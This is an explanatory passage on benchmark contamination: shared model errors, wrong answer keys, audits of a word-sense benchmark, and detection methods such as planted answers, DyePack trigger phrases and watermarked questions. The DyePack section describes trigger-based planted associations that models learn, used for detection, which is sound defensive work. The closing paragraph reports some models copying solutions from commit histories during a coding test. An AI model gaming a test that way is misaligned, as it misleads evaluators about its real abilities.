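Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a different measure. They calculated

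*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. A value of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent ones would. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers, and *κ* still rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more agreement, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend.

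Other sets of questions give similar results. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models also share errors on questions without answer options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates and found that they tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme cases. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions barely changed the models' average errors. However, two models that both guess too high rarely give exactly the same number.

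Some of the agreement comes from habits unrelated to a question's content. If two models tend to answer "A" when unsure, they will agree more than a third of the time. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options and found that such a preference followed the letter rather than the answer, although the effect depended largely on one small model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for these preferences by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions. On 46 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 shared more wrong answers with each of three Claude models than the shuffled data predicted, significantly so for two of them. Letter preferences therefore can't explain all of the agreement.

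### What this does to the baseline match rate

If the person who wrote a wrong key made mistakes the way another model does, the share of a model's MMLU mistakes that land on the keyed option (*s* in the match-rate formula) would be about 60% instead of one third. The baseline match rate would nearly double, so a single match would provide a little over half as much evidence of recall.

Kim and colleagues compared models with each other, but people write most answer keys. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) compared models with students on 3,202 four-option questions, each answered by at least 50 students. When the smallest Qwen model gave a wrong answer, it chose the students' most common wrong option 51.6% of the time, and larger models did so up to 59% of the time. Leaked answer keys are an unlikely explanation, because a model that had memorized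 them would have answered correctly. A key-writer who makes the most common mistake can therefore expect models that answer wrongly to make the same mistake more than half the time. The rate will be lower if the key-writer's mistake is unusual.

Errors in MMLU's answer keys can also distort counts of shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues treated the keys as correct, so if a key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, the pair counts as sharing a mistake. The count also misses pairs that both give a wrong key's answer, because the leaderboard marks those answers as correct.

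The resulting error should be larger for better models. Gema and colleagues estimate that 1.42% of MMLU's questions have a wrong key. Suppose two models both miss the key on 20% of the questions, and both give the true answer wherever the key is wrong. Questions with wrong keys then make up about 7% of their joint misses. For two stronger models that both miss the key on only 5% of the questions, the share is 28%. If each pair gives the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both models really get wrong, the measured agreement rates would be 63% and 71%. Wrong keys could therefore explain part of the finding that accurate models make similar mistakes, but they can't explain why agreement is so far above chance in general.

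### Leaks that produce shared mistakes

Contamination could cause some of the correlation. Two models might both have trained on a web page that reprints a question with a wrong answer that differs from MMLU's key. They might also have memorized a correct answer from the original source, such as the textbook behind many of the Virology questions, and lost the point because MMLU's key is wrong. Memorizing MMLU's key would not produce shared mistakes, because the leaderboard would mark those answers as correct.

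Models can also share mistakes because one was trained on the other's output or because both were built from the same base model. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A shared origin or a fault in the leaderboard's data seems a more likely explanation for such close agreement than common misconceptions.

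This makes it risky to estimate the baseline from other models. Suppose a model with no exposure would match 10% of a benchmark's wrong keys, but every available model has trained on a leaked copy and recalls 20% of those keys. Each model will match 28% of the wrong keys, because it recalls 20% and matches a tenth of the remaining 80% without recalling them. An auditor who takes 28% as the baseline will conclude that none of the models recalled anything. Comparing a model with others, as Land and Bikel did, can show that it was more exposed than the rest, but not that a leak reached them all.

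Models whose training ended before the benchmark appeared could provide a cleaner baseline, but they are usually older and weaker. Liu and colleagues' approach suggests another baseline, the wrong options that people choose when they haven't seen the answer key.

### Tempting and mechanical errors

How likely a model is to match a wrong key without seeing it depends on how the key became wrong. One ImageNet picture is labeled "tick". The model that flagged the label proposed "scorpion", and the Mechanical Turk workers accepted the correction. The animal is actually a camel spider, which looks something like a scorpion and is also called a wind scorpion, but belongs to a different order of arachnids from scorpions. The workers saw the model's suggestion, so their mistake was not fully independent, but many people would make it unprompted. If ImageNet adopted "scorpion" as the key, the model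 would match a wrong key that did not exist when it gave its answer.

A mechanical error is different. Suppose a program copying quiz answers into a benchmark skips a line, so every later question gets the next question's answer letter. A question about which organ produces insulin might then have "lung" as its key instead of "pancreas". Nobody who knows the answer would choose "lung", and someone guessing would have no particular reason to. The Ebola question in MMLU may be a real case, if its key went wrong during extraction.

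If half of unexposed models would choose "scorpion" and 1% would choose "lung", a match on "lung" is 50 times stronger evidence of recall than a match on "scorpion". Matching several shifted answers in a row would be even stronger evidence, because a misconception about one question doesn't help a model match the misplaced answer to the next.

Some mechanical errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. The IMDB dataset takes its labels for film reviews from their star ratings, with four or less out of ten counted as negative and seven or more as positive. If fans of a certain kind of film often write affectionate reviews but give low scores, a model trained on other reviews from the site could learn this pattern and reproduce the wrong labels. A skipped line in an answer key creates no such connection between a question and its wrong answer, so a model can't learn the error from other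 examples.

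## Re-scoring word sense answers after correcting the key

Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing which of a word's dictionary senses fits a given sentence. In one test sentence, American companies won stakes in two of ten "fields" at an auction. The answer options come from WordNet, a large lexical database that lists 17 senses of the noun "field", including an enclosed piece of farmland and a region with something valuable underground. The answer key gave the farmland sense, which is wrong because the article is about Iraqi oil.

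Three lexicographers corrected this label for *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, by Vassili Philippov and colleagues, most of whom work for Glite, a company building a dictionary for language learners. The paper uses the corrected key, lexEN, to re-score answers that models had given without seeing it. A model that had memorized the old labels should score lower on the corrected key than on the old one.

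### Three keys for the same sentences

In 2017 Alessandro Raganato and colleagues merged five older test sets into what became the standard English benchmark. For *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2022), Maru, Conia and colleagues had a linguist revise its answer key. Philippov and colleagues started from the revised key, which covers 4,917 words in context.

Having three lexicographers review every item would have cost too much, so models picked out the suspicious labels. Eight variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 voted on each item, and an item went to review if at least six disagreed with the 2022 label. Two other systems helped to grade how strongly the models agreed on an alternative, but did not affect which items were flagged. The vote flagged 363 items.

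The lexicographers worked independently and did not know which sense was the existing label or which a model preferred. If two of the three chose the same sense, it became the new label. They kept 307 items, changing the label on 211 and upholding it on 96. They dropped the other 56, either because at least two of them found no answerable question or because all three chose different senses.

The reviewers did get one hint, because the software highlighted the senses that earlier annotators or the models had considered plausible, to make long lists easier to read. The instructions warned that the right sense might not be highlighted, but Philippov and colleagues did not measure whether the highlights influenced the reviewers' choices.

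Some of the 211 old labels were plainly false, like the farmland one, but others were debatable. WordNet has separate senses of "however" for conceding a point and for drawing a contrast, and the reviewers moved one instance from the first to the second. All three reviewers agreed on the exact sense for only 124 of the 307 items they kept. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, GPT-5.5's gain from the new key shrank from 3.8 percentage points to 1.3. So most of that gain came from fine distinctions, where an old label may be less apt than the new one but not false.

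### What happened to the scores

The table shows how the same answers scored against each key on the 4,861 items that remained. The last two columns count the items on which a system gained or lost a point when the 2026 key replaced the 2022 key.

| System | 2017 key | 2022 key | 2026 key | Items gained | Items lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 190 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 177 | 17 |
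| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% | – | – |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% | 113 | 79 |
| BEM | 76.6% | 79.3% | 79.7% | 95 | 79 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% | – | – |
| Most frequent sense | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.6% | – | – |

The first three systems are general-purpose language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ConSeC, BEM and SANDWiCH are specialized systems trained on sentences that people labelled with word senses. The last row shows a rule that always picks the sense WordNet lists first, which is usually the most common one.

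GPT-5.5 gained a point on 190 of the 211 changed items and lost one on five (about 2.4%), where its answer had matched the old key but not the new one. A model reproducing the old key would have lost points overall. The models could not have memorized the new labels either, because those labels did not exist when the models were trained. Philippov and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 reached the same judgments as the lexicographers through its own competence, though they call this "evidence, not proof".

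The argument is sound for the 211 changed items. Any old label that GPT-5.5 recalled and gave as its answer would count as a match with the old key. It had few matches, so it was reciting the old key on very few of these items, if any. Whether this is also true of the rest of the benchmark depends on how the 211 items were chosen.

### Why the older systems matched more old labels

ConSeC and BEM each lost a point on 79 of the changed items, so each had matched 37% of the old labels. That is 15 times GPT-5.5's rate, but it doesn't show that they had seen the test key, because their training data could also explain the matches.

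Both systems learned from SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators had tagged words with WordNet senses. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 tagged words, and the new label differed from the original for 21.3% of them. They then retrained ConSeC, BEM and a third system, ESCHER, on the new labels and changed nothing else. ConSeC's score rose from 81.6% to 84.1% on the 2017 key and from 82.3% to 87.6% on the 2022 key. BEM and ESCHER improved by similar amounts.

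The improvement came entirely from words whose correct sense is not the first one in WordNet. The systems retrained on GPT-5.5's labels gained 11.7 to 17.6 points on those words and lost a little on the others. This suggests that SemCor's annotators chose the first sense too often and that the systems had learned to do the same. If the annotators of the test sentences shared this habit, a system trained on SemCor would reproduce some of their errors, much as networks trained on ImageNet appear to do.

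This is a controlled experiment on training labels, so it is better evidence than the ImageNet comparisons. However, Philippov and colleagues do not report how many of the 211 old labels the retrained systems still matched. The retrained systems scored much higher on the 2026 key, but GPT-5.5 both relabelled SemCor and helped select the items for correction, so some of that rise may reflect GPT-5.5's own labelling tendencies.

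SANDWiCH's scores are harder to explain. Guzman Olivares, Quijano and Liberatore introduced the system in *SANDWiCH* (2025). It has the highest score in the table on the 2017 key, ahead even of GPT-5.5, but it is the only system whose score fell with each correction. Philippov and colleagues note the decline but don't give a cause.

The first fall, from 86.6% to 86.1%, is more surprising than the second. The 2022 revision added acceptable senses to many items, which can only raise a score, and every other system in the table gained at least 2.4 points from the revision. SANDWiCH must have matched so many of the labels removed in 2022 that its losses outweighed its gains. Its score still falls at this step, by a full point, when related senses are merged. At the second step, its net loss of about 0.9 points means it matched roughly 44 more of the old labels than of the new ones.

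This pattern could come from a memorized test key, from training data with errors very similar to those in the test sets, or from developers choosing the version of the system that did best on the 2017 key. SemCor's errors alone probably don't explain it, because ConSeC, BEM and ESCHER learned from SemCor and still gained at the first step. Searching SANDWiCH's training data for the test sentences would be a good place to start.

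### Memorized labels would not have reached review

An item reached the lexicographers only if at least six of the eight GPT-5.5 variants rejected its label. If GPT-5.5 had memorized a wrong label, most of the variants would have given that label, so the item would not have reached the lexicographers and the wrong label would have stayed in the 2026 key. GPT-5.5 would then have scored a point for it under both keys.

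The rule filters out memorized labels very effectively. If each variant independently has a 10% chance of giving the old label, the item has a 96% chance of being flagged. That falls to 14% if each variant's chance is 50%, and to about two in 100,000 if it is 90%. Variants of the same model are not independent, but items are still clearly less likely to be flagged when the variants tend to give the old label. On average, the variants can match at most a quarter of the old labels on flagged items, however many labels they have memorized across the benchmark.

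The 96 labels that the lexicographers upheld show how strong this effect is. GPT-5.5 answered 203 of the 307 reviewed items (66.1%) correctly. Of those 203, 190 had changed labels, so at most 13 had upheld labels. GPT-5.5 therefore matched at most 14% of the upheld labels, compared with about 98% of the labels that nobody reviewed. This suggests that its low match rate on the old labels that were changed is mostly due to selection, because the review gathered items on which GPT-5.5 disagreed with the key, whether or not the key was wrong.

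Suppose, for example, that the 2022 key contains 350 wrong labels and GPT-5.5 has memorized 140 of them. The panel flags the other 210, the lexicographers correct them, and GPT-5.5 gains on nearly all of them and loses on almost none. The result would look the same if GPT-5.5 had memorized nothing and the key had contained only 210 wrong labels, so the memorization test can't distinguish the two cases.

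Philippov and colleagues say that the reviewed items are not a random sample, and decline to estimate an error rate for the whole benchmark. But they treat errors outside the flagged items as a separate sampling question, when those errors also affect the memorization test, because the unflagged wrong labels are the ones GPT-5.5 is most likely to have memorized.

### Do the other models solve the problem?

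Philippov and colleagues offer several replies to the worry that GPT-5.5 shaped the corrections. Gemini and Claude had no part in the flagging, yet they gained 2.8 and 3.3 points from the new key. Claude Fable 5 came out only after the flagging was finished. (A safety filter stopped it from answering 297 items, which an older Claude model answered instead, but leaving out the affected items barely changes its gain on the corrected labels.)

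These results show that the new labels reflect more than GPT-5.5's own preferences. They also limit how many old labels Claude could have memorized that GPT-5.5 had not. The panel would not have filtered out such labels, so Claude would have lost points on them. Claude lost points on 17 of the 211 changed items, or 8%. Allowing for sampling error, it was probably reproducing from memory no more than about 12% of the old labels that GPT-5.5 rejected.

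The test excludes Claude's answers on labels that both models had memorized, because GPT-5.5 would have kept those labels out of the review. Claude's later release doesn't solve this, because it gave Anthropic more time to train on the public key. All three models probably trained on much of the same public text, so if one memorized a label, the others are more likely to have memorized it than an average label.

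On the 307 reviewed items, the models also agreed with one another far more than with the lexicographers (Cohen's kappa of 0.788 versus 0.549). Philippov and colleagues attribute the high agreement partly to shared biases, and Kim and colleagues found that models share many of their mistakes on other benchmarks. Three models that reject the same label are therefore weaker evidence against it than three independent judges would be.

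The corrections could have favoured GPT-5.5 even though Claude scored higher on the reviewed items, with 68.1% right against 66.1%. Claude's lead comes from the 96 labels that the lexicographers upheld, where the flagging rule had put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage. Claude matched up to 32 of these labels and GPT-5.5 at most 13. On the changed labels, GPT-5.5 led by 190 to 177.

The most useful test of whether GPT-5.5 memorized wrong labels is a check of the 4,554 items that nobody reviewed. Philippov and colleagues looked for labels that models from five other families rejected. All five rejected the label on 16 items, and at least four did on 51. If GPT-5.5 had memorized hundreds of wrong labels that the other families had not, many more such items should have turned up.

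Even 51 items could change the result, though. If lexicographers overturned their labels as often as they overturned the flagged ones, about 30 would be wrong. If GPT-5.5 had given the old label on all 30, its match rate on wrong labels would rise from 2.4% to about 15%. Some of those matches might be shared mistakes rather than recall. The check also relies on models again, so it can't find a wrong label that most of the model families have memorized.

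### The 2022 revision avoids this selection

Maru and colleagues had a linguist check the whole benchmark, with two exceptions, instead of using models to decide which labels to check. The linguist, who had long experience of tagging words with WordNet senses, skipped words with only one sense and one test set that researchers usually reserve for development. That left 5,523 items.

The linguist found at least one wrong sense in the labels of 8.0% of the items, or about 440. The rate was 17.8% among 500 items that seven leading systems had all got wrong, and 7.0% among the rest. Because the rest are so numerous, they had about four fifths of the wrong labels. At least one system had matched the key on each of those items, so an audit limited to items that every system failed would have missed them.

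The linguist saw the existing labels and may have accepted some doubtful ones. But that bias has nothing to do with which labels GPT-5.5 later memorized, so the 2022 corrections are a fairer sample for the memorization test.

GPT-5.5's score rose by 6.4 points at this step, a net gain of about 310 items. Two things could produce this rise even in a model that had memorized some labels. First, the linguist added acceptable senses to 9.4% of the items without removing any. These additions can only raise a model's score, and the gains could hide losses on other items. Second, Maru and colleagues put the new labels on GitHub in 2022, so GPT-5.5 may have trained on them. A model that had memorized the 2022 key would score higher when that key replaced the 2017 one.

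Each correction has a weakness that the other avoids. The items for the 2022 correction were chosen independently of GPT-5.5, but the new labels became public before the model was trained. The 2026 labels could not have been in its training data, but the choice of items shown to the experts depended on its answers.

One could avoid both problems with the 2022 step by taking only the items whose 2017 label the linguist judged wrong and counting how often each model gives that label. Added senses would not affect the count, and memorizing the 2022 key would not lead a model to give the 2017 answer. If a model had memorized both keys, the 2022 key might hide some recall of the 2017 key, but any excess of old-label matches over the baseline would still be informative. The labels and the models' individual answers are public, so the count needs no new annotation.

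### A statistical audit with the same gap

Land and Bikel's audit, which exposed the suspicious Skywork reward model, also finds wrong keys by looking for disagreement among models. It treats the 114 models as test-takers and applies item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's properties.

For each question, the method describes how the chance of matching the key, *P*, changes with a model's ability, *θ*:

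*P* = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + e^(−*k*(*θ* − *q*))).

*L* is the chance for very weak models and *U* is the chance for very strong ones. The question's difficulty, *q*, sets the ability at which the curve is halfway between the two, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. On a hard four-option question with a correct key, *L* might be 0.25 because weak models guess, and *U* should be close to 1.

If the key is wrong, strong models should reject it more often than weak ones. Land and Bikel therefore fit two curves to each question, one with *U* fixed at 1, which climbs to certain agreement with the key, and one with *U* fixed at 0, which ends in certain disagreement. They flag the question if the second curve fits the models' answers better, and they rank flagged questions by how much better it fits.

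Land and Bikel flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions they fitted and used GPT-5.4 to check the keys. Excluding questions it labeled subjective, GPT-5.4 marked the key wrong in 95% of the 200 highest-ranked cases. It rated 81% of all the flagged questions as having a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Land and Bikel describe these verdicts as a stand-in for human review, which would have been impractical for about 20,000 questions.

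The 95% is the method's precision, the share of its top flags that are right. It doesn't measure how many wrong keys the method misses. Three percent of the roughly 18,300 unflagged questions is about 550, compared with about 710 faulty questions among those flagged, so even by GPT-5.4's count the method misses a large share of the problems. GPT-5.4 is also likely to miss wrong keys that strong models accept, because it relies on those models' arguments.

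The method can miss a memorized wrong key in two cases. In the first, weak models guess on a question and strong ones have memorized its wrong key. Agreement with the key then rises with ability, as it would on a hard question with a correct key, so the first curve fits better and the question isn't flagged. In the second, every generative model gives the same answer. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 such questions before fitting, so the method couldn't flag them. On most of these, all the models had matched the key. Land and Bikel looked separately at the questions where all the models had contradicted it.

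The method also overestimates the ability of a model that has memorized many keys, because it scores ability by how often a model agrees with them. It then treats that model's agreement with a wrong key as the judgment of a strong test-taker.

Skywork's model stood out only because most strong models rejected the labels it accepted. If the other models had also trained on the leaked key, the method would not have flagged those labels.

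The method can also flag a correct key. Weak models may guess while stronger ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a wrong key. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged questions as a list for people to review.

### Auditing a random sample

Auditors can avoid this selection by choosing the questions at random, before looking at any model's answers. Gema and colleagues chose their MMLU questions this way, although their annotators compared their own answers with the key as they worked. For a memorization test, it would be better to hide the key from annotators as well.

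A word sense audit could give each reviewer the sentence, its context and all the candidate senses in random order, with nothing highlighted to show which sense was the old label. Reviewers would record their choices, then mark any other senses that a careful reader might accept. Auditors would count the old label as wrong only if no reviewer accepted it, which would exclude most cases like "however". They would finalize the list of wrong labels before counting how many each model had matched.

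Auditors could keep the lexicographers' reviews of the 363 flagged items and add a random sample of the 4,554 that nobody has reviewed, although the flagged items would need the same second look. If they sampled 1,000, each wrong label they found would represent about 4.6 among the 4,554. Philippov and colleagues plan to put a random sample through their original review process, and they suggest repeating some reviews without highlights.

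Such a sample may contain too few wrong labels to give a precise result. If 1% of the unreviewed labels are wrong, 1,000 items would contain about ten wrong labels, and all 4,554 would contain only about 46. If a model matched five of the ten, its true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%, and the auditors would still have to subtract the matches due to shared mistakes. The 2017 key is a better target because, at the error rate that Maru and colleagues found, a random sample of 1,000 items would contain about 80 wrong labels.

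## Benchmarks with planted answers

A benchmark's makers can avoid both the shortage of wrong labels and the uncertainty about shared mistakes by planting answers. Before publishing the test, they randomly choose the recorded answers to some questions, so those answers are arbitrary or even false. They can plant as many as they need, and they know how often a model that never saw the planted answers would match them.

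If a benchmark's makers roll a ten-sided die to choose the key from ten options, a model that hasn't seen the key has a one in ten chance of matching it, whatever its knowledge or habits. For an accidental error, such as 265 minutes for the train journey, an auditor can only estimate that chance.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Suppose a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article. To test a model later, the publisher ranks all possible nine-digit numbers by the probability the model assigns to each in that place, and concludes that the model was trained on the article only if the real number is in the top 1%. The false positive rate, the chance of reaching that conclusion about a model that wasn't trained on the article, is then at most 1%, because the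 publisher chose the number at random and that model's ranking doesn't depend on the choice.

Ordinary text offers no such guarantee. The publisher would need to know how the model would have responded to the article without training on it, and retraining a large model to find out is too expensive. Researchers often use texts published after the model's training as a comparison, but those may differ in topic and style. Tests that ask a model to complete a problem also need such a comparison. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) reports that models shown the first 80% of a mathematics problem they could not have seen before reproduced the rest exactly in 8.6% of cases, an estimate based on only 60 problems.

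### Several right answers and one random key

In *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?*, Takashi Ishida and colleagues (2025) propose a way to plant answers without using false ones. The benchmark's makers alter each question so that it has several correct answers, choose one at random and publish only that one as the key.

The train question could end with "Add either 1 or 2 to the number of minutes and give the result." Since the journey takes 205 minutes, both 206 and 207 would be correct. The benchmark's makers would flip a coin to decide which one to publish, say 207. Someone who reads the key then can't tell whether the journey takes 205 or 206 minutes.

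A model that works out the journey time always gives a correct answer, but it has only an even chance of matching the key. An unexposed model can therefore expect to score at most 50% if every question has two correct answers, or 1/*k* if every question has *k*. A model may prefer adding 1 to adding 2, but that doesn't raise its expected score, because a coin flip chooses the key.

The ceiling is an average, and luck can carry an unexposed model past it. On 100 questions, a model that always answers correctly will match more than 50 keys about 46% of the time. The makers therefore need to know how improbable a given score is. If a model has probability *p* of matching each of *n* keys, the probability of at least *x* matches is

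P(*X* ≥ *x*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed over *i* from *x* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* questions from *n*. This is a one-sided binomial test. Suppose a model scores 65 on the 100 questions. With *p* = 0.5, the probability of 65 or more matches is about 0.002, so luck is a poor explanation. A score of 59 would be enough for a false positive rate below 5%, and 63 for one below 1%. A model that gets some questions wrong is even less likely to reach these scores without seeing the keys.

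More correct answers per question make the test more sensitive. With ten, the ceiling is 10%, and a score of 20 out of 100 is about as improbable as 65 was with two. A model that can solve every question reaches 20 by recalling about 11 keys, compared with 30 keys to reach 65. But more correct answers also shrink the score differences between models. If one model can solve ten more questions than another, their expected scores differ by five points with two correct answers per question and by only one point with ten.

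The 0.002 applies to a single model. The makers flip the coin once for each question, so all models are scored against the same results. If a family of related models usually adds 1, and the coin happened to select that answer 65 times, the whole family would score 65. Five similar models scoring above the ceiling may therefore be little more evidence than one.

Recall can also go unnoticed when a model scores below the ceiling. Suppose a model has memorized 30 of the 100 keys and can solve 60% of the other 70 questions. It matches the 30 memorized keys and the keys to about half of the 42 questions it solves, so it gets an unremarkable score of about 51.

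The makers could still catch this model if they kept a list of both correct answers to each question. Answers that a model works out should match the key about as often as they match the correct answer that lost the coin flip. This model gives the key 51 times and the other correct answer only 21 times. If each of those 72 answers had an even chance of matching the key, 51 or more would match only about three times in 10,000. The difference, 51 − 21 = 30, also estimates how many keys the model recalled.

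### Trigger phrases with random answers

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small share of doctored questions to a benchmark, with planted answers that are mostly false. It leaves most of the benchmark unchanged, so scores on the ordinary questions keep their full range. The method is named after the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money.

Each doctored question ends with a trigger, a harmless phrase such as "Find the hidden gem!" or "Go with your gut feeling." For each trigger, the makers draw one answer option at random and mark it as correct for every question containing the phrase. If they draw A, they mark A as correct even when the right answer is J. A model that trains on the test can learn to choose A whenever it sees the phrase.

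To check a model, the makers find the option it chose most often across all the questions with a given trigger. If that is the option they drew, the trigger counts as activated. They repeat this for each trigger and count the activations.

With ten options, an unexposed model has a 10% chance of activating any one trigger, even if it always answers "A" when unsure. The same binomial formula gives the false positive rate, where *n* is the number of triggers and *p* is 1 divided by the number of options. For seven or more activations out of eight, that rate is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸, or about 7 in 10 million.

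Cheng and colleagues tested this on five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used seven subjects from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and 22 categories from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The BIG-Bench Hard questions had seven options. They also used 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and written responses. Alpaca has no options, so they sorted responses into ten groups by opening words. Nine groups had a set opening, such as "Ah, an interesting one!", and the tenth held everything else.

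They replaced a tenth of each test with doctored questions and trained each model on the altered data for one pass. The table shows how many of eight triggers each model activated before and after this training.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, before | MMLU-Pro, after | BIG-Bench Hard, before | BIG-Bench Hard, after | Alpaca, before | Alpaca, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
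| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemma-7B | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

No model activated more than one trigger before training. After training, the only doubtful case was Llama-2 on Alpaca, which activated four of eight triggers. The binomial formula gives a false positive rate of 0.5% for that result (the paper prints 5.02%, apparently a misplaced decimal point). With six triggers, Llama-2 again activated four, which lowers the rate to 0.13%.

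Using several triggers reduces the risk of falsely flagging a model that hasn't trained on the test. When Cheng and colleagues used only one trigger on MMLU-Pro, two of the five models activated it before any training on the doctored questions. Qwen and Mistral chose the drawn option on only 16% and 17% of those questions, but it was still their most frequent answer, so a benchmark with this single trigger would have wrongly flagged both. Small tests can't support many triggers, though, because a model needs enough examples of each phrase to learn which answer goes with it.

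The models learned the triggers much better than the ordinary answer keys. In the eight-trigger version of MMLU-Pro, the trained Llama-2 gave the recorded answer on every doctored question but on only 62% of the others. It didn't need to memorize each doctored question, because a simple rule linking a phrase to an option covered each group. A network can similarly learn ImageNet annotators' habits, but the rules Llama-2 learned exist only in the published test.

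The models trained on benchmark questions far more intensively than models usually do. In a harder version of the test, Cheng and colleagues mixed 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions with 5,200 from BIG-Bench Hard and looked only for the MMLU-Pro triggers. The five models still activated between five and eight of the eight triggers, and the false positive rate at five is 0.04%. But this mixture contained only 1.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and models train on vastly more text before any fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues lacked the computing power to test the method even at 10 billion tokens. Benchmark makers also have to keep the triggers secret, because a developer who spots the phrases could remove the doctored questions.

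### Watermarked questions

Benchmark creators can plant a marker without changing the answer key. BIG-bench, the larger collection from which BIG-Bench Hard was drawn, contains a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that marks its files. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the practice has not spread, and MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and MATH have no canary.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, hide the mark in the wording of the questions. A language model rephrases each question using a secret code. At each step, the code uses the preceding words to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the rephrasing model favours green tokens. To test a suspect model, the benchmark's makers have it read the questions and predict each next token. A model that never trained on the questions should predict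 green tokens about half the time, so a binomial test applies again, with thousands of predictions instead of eight triggers.

Sander and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on 10 billion tokens and inserted the watermarked benchmarks a set number of times. After four exposures, scores on 5,000 MMLU questions rose by 5.1 percentage points, and the statistical test gave a *p*-value of about 2 in a million. On ARC-Challenge, a smaller set of science questions, scores rose by 3.1 points, but the *p*-value was only 0.06. After eight exposures, scores rose by about ten points on all three benchmarks, and every *p*-value was below 0.0001.

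Watermarking keeps the answer keys correct and can detect a leak diluted by other training data, which is an advantage over trigger phrases. However, it requires access to the model's token predictions, which companies often don't provide. It also involves rephrasing the questions, which spoiled some of them, particularly in mathematics. A developer who trains a model to produce only the answers, and not the questions, would escape detection.

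Sander and colleagues mistakenly describe the *p*-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is uncontaminated. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the model is uncontaminated. If 1,000 clean models and ten contaminated ones are tested with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test will flag about one clean model. Even if it also flags all ten contaminated ones, about one in eleven flagged models will be clean.

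### Score ceilings from accidental errors

Accidental errors also put a ceiling on honest scores. If a share *w* of the keys are wrong and an unexposed model matches a share *b* of those, the most it can expect to score is

(1 − *w*) + *wb*.

If 10% of the keys are wrong and the baseline rate of matching them is 30%, the ceiling without recall is 93%. A score clearly above that suggests recall, provided the audit counted the wrong keys correctly.

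On most benchmarks this ceiling is too high to be useful. Wrong keys make up about 1.4% of MMLU, so the ceiling is at least 98.6%. A model that would score 90% without a leak could recall every wrong key and gain less than 1.5 percentage points. Estimating recall from only the questions with wrong keys is much more sensitive.

SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks taken from real software projects, looks like a better case. Automated tests, rather than a written key, decide whether a model's code is correct. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If no model could honestly pass a broken task, the highest honest pass rate would be about 70%. Yet pass rates had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to a second-hand summary, NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation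 flaws*.

A broken task is not always impossible to pass, though. The same summary reports that human reviewers found tests with low coverage in 9.4% of the tasks. Such tests check too little of the code, so they tend to accept wrong solutions rather than reject right ones. If those tasks had no other fault, the ceiling would be about 79%, and 80.3% would barely exceed it. (Many tasks had several faults, so the true adjustment is probably smaller.)

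The ceiling also depends on the auditor. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit that estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, which would put the ceiling at 76% to 85%. Some of those tasks may be solvable, because some tests require the exact class name that the project's programmers used, and a model could guess a conventional name without having seen it.

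A model could also score above the true ceiling without having been trained on the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions during the test. They found the solutions in the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

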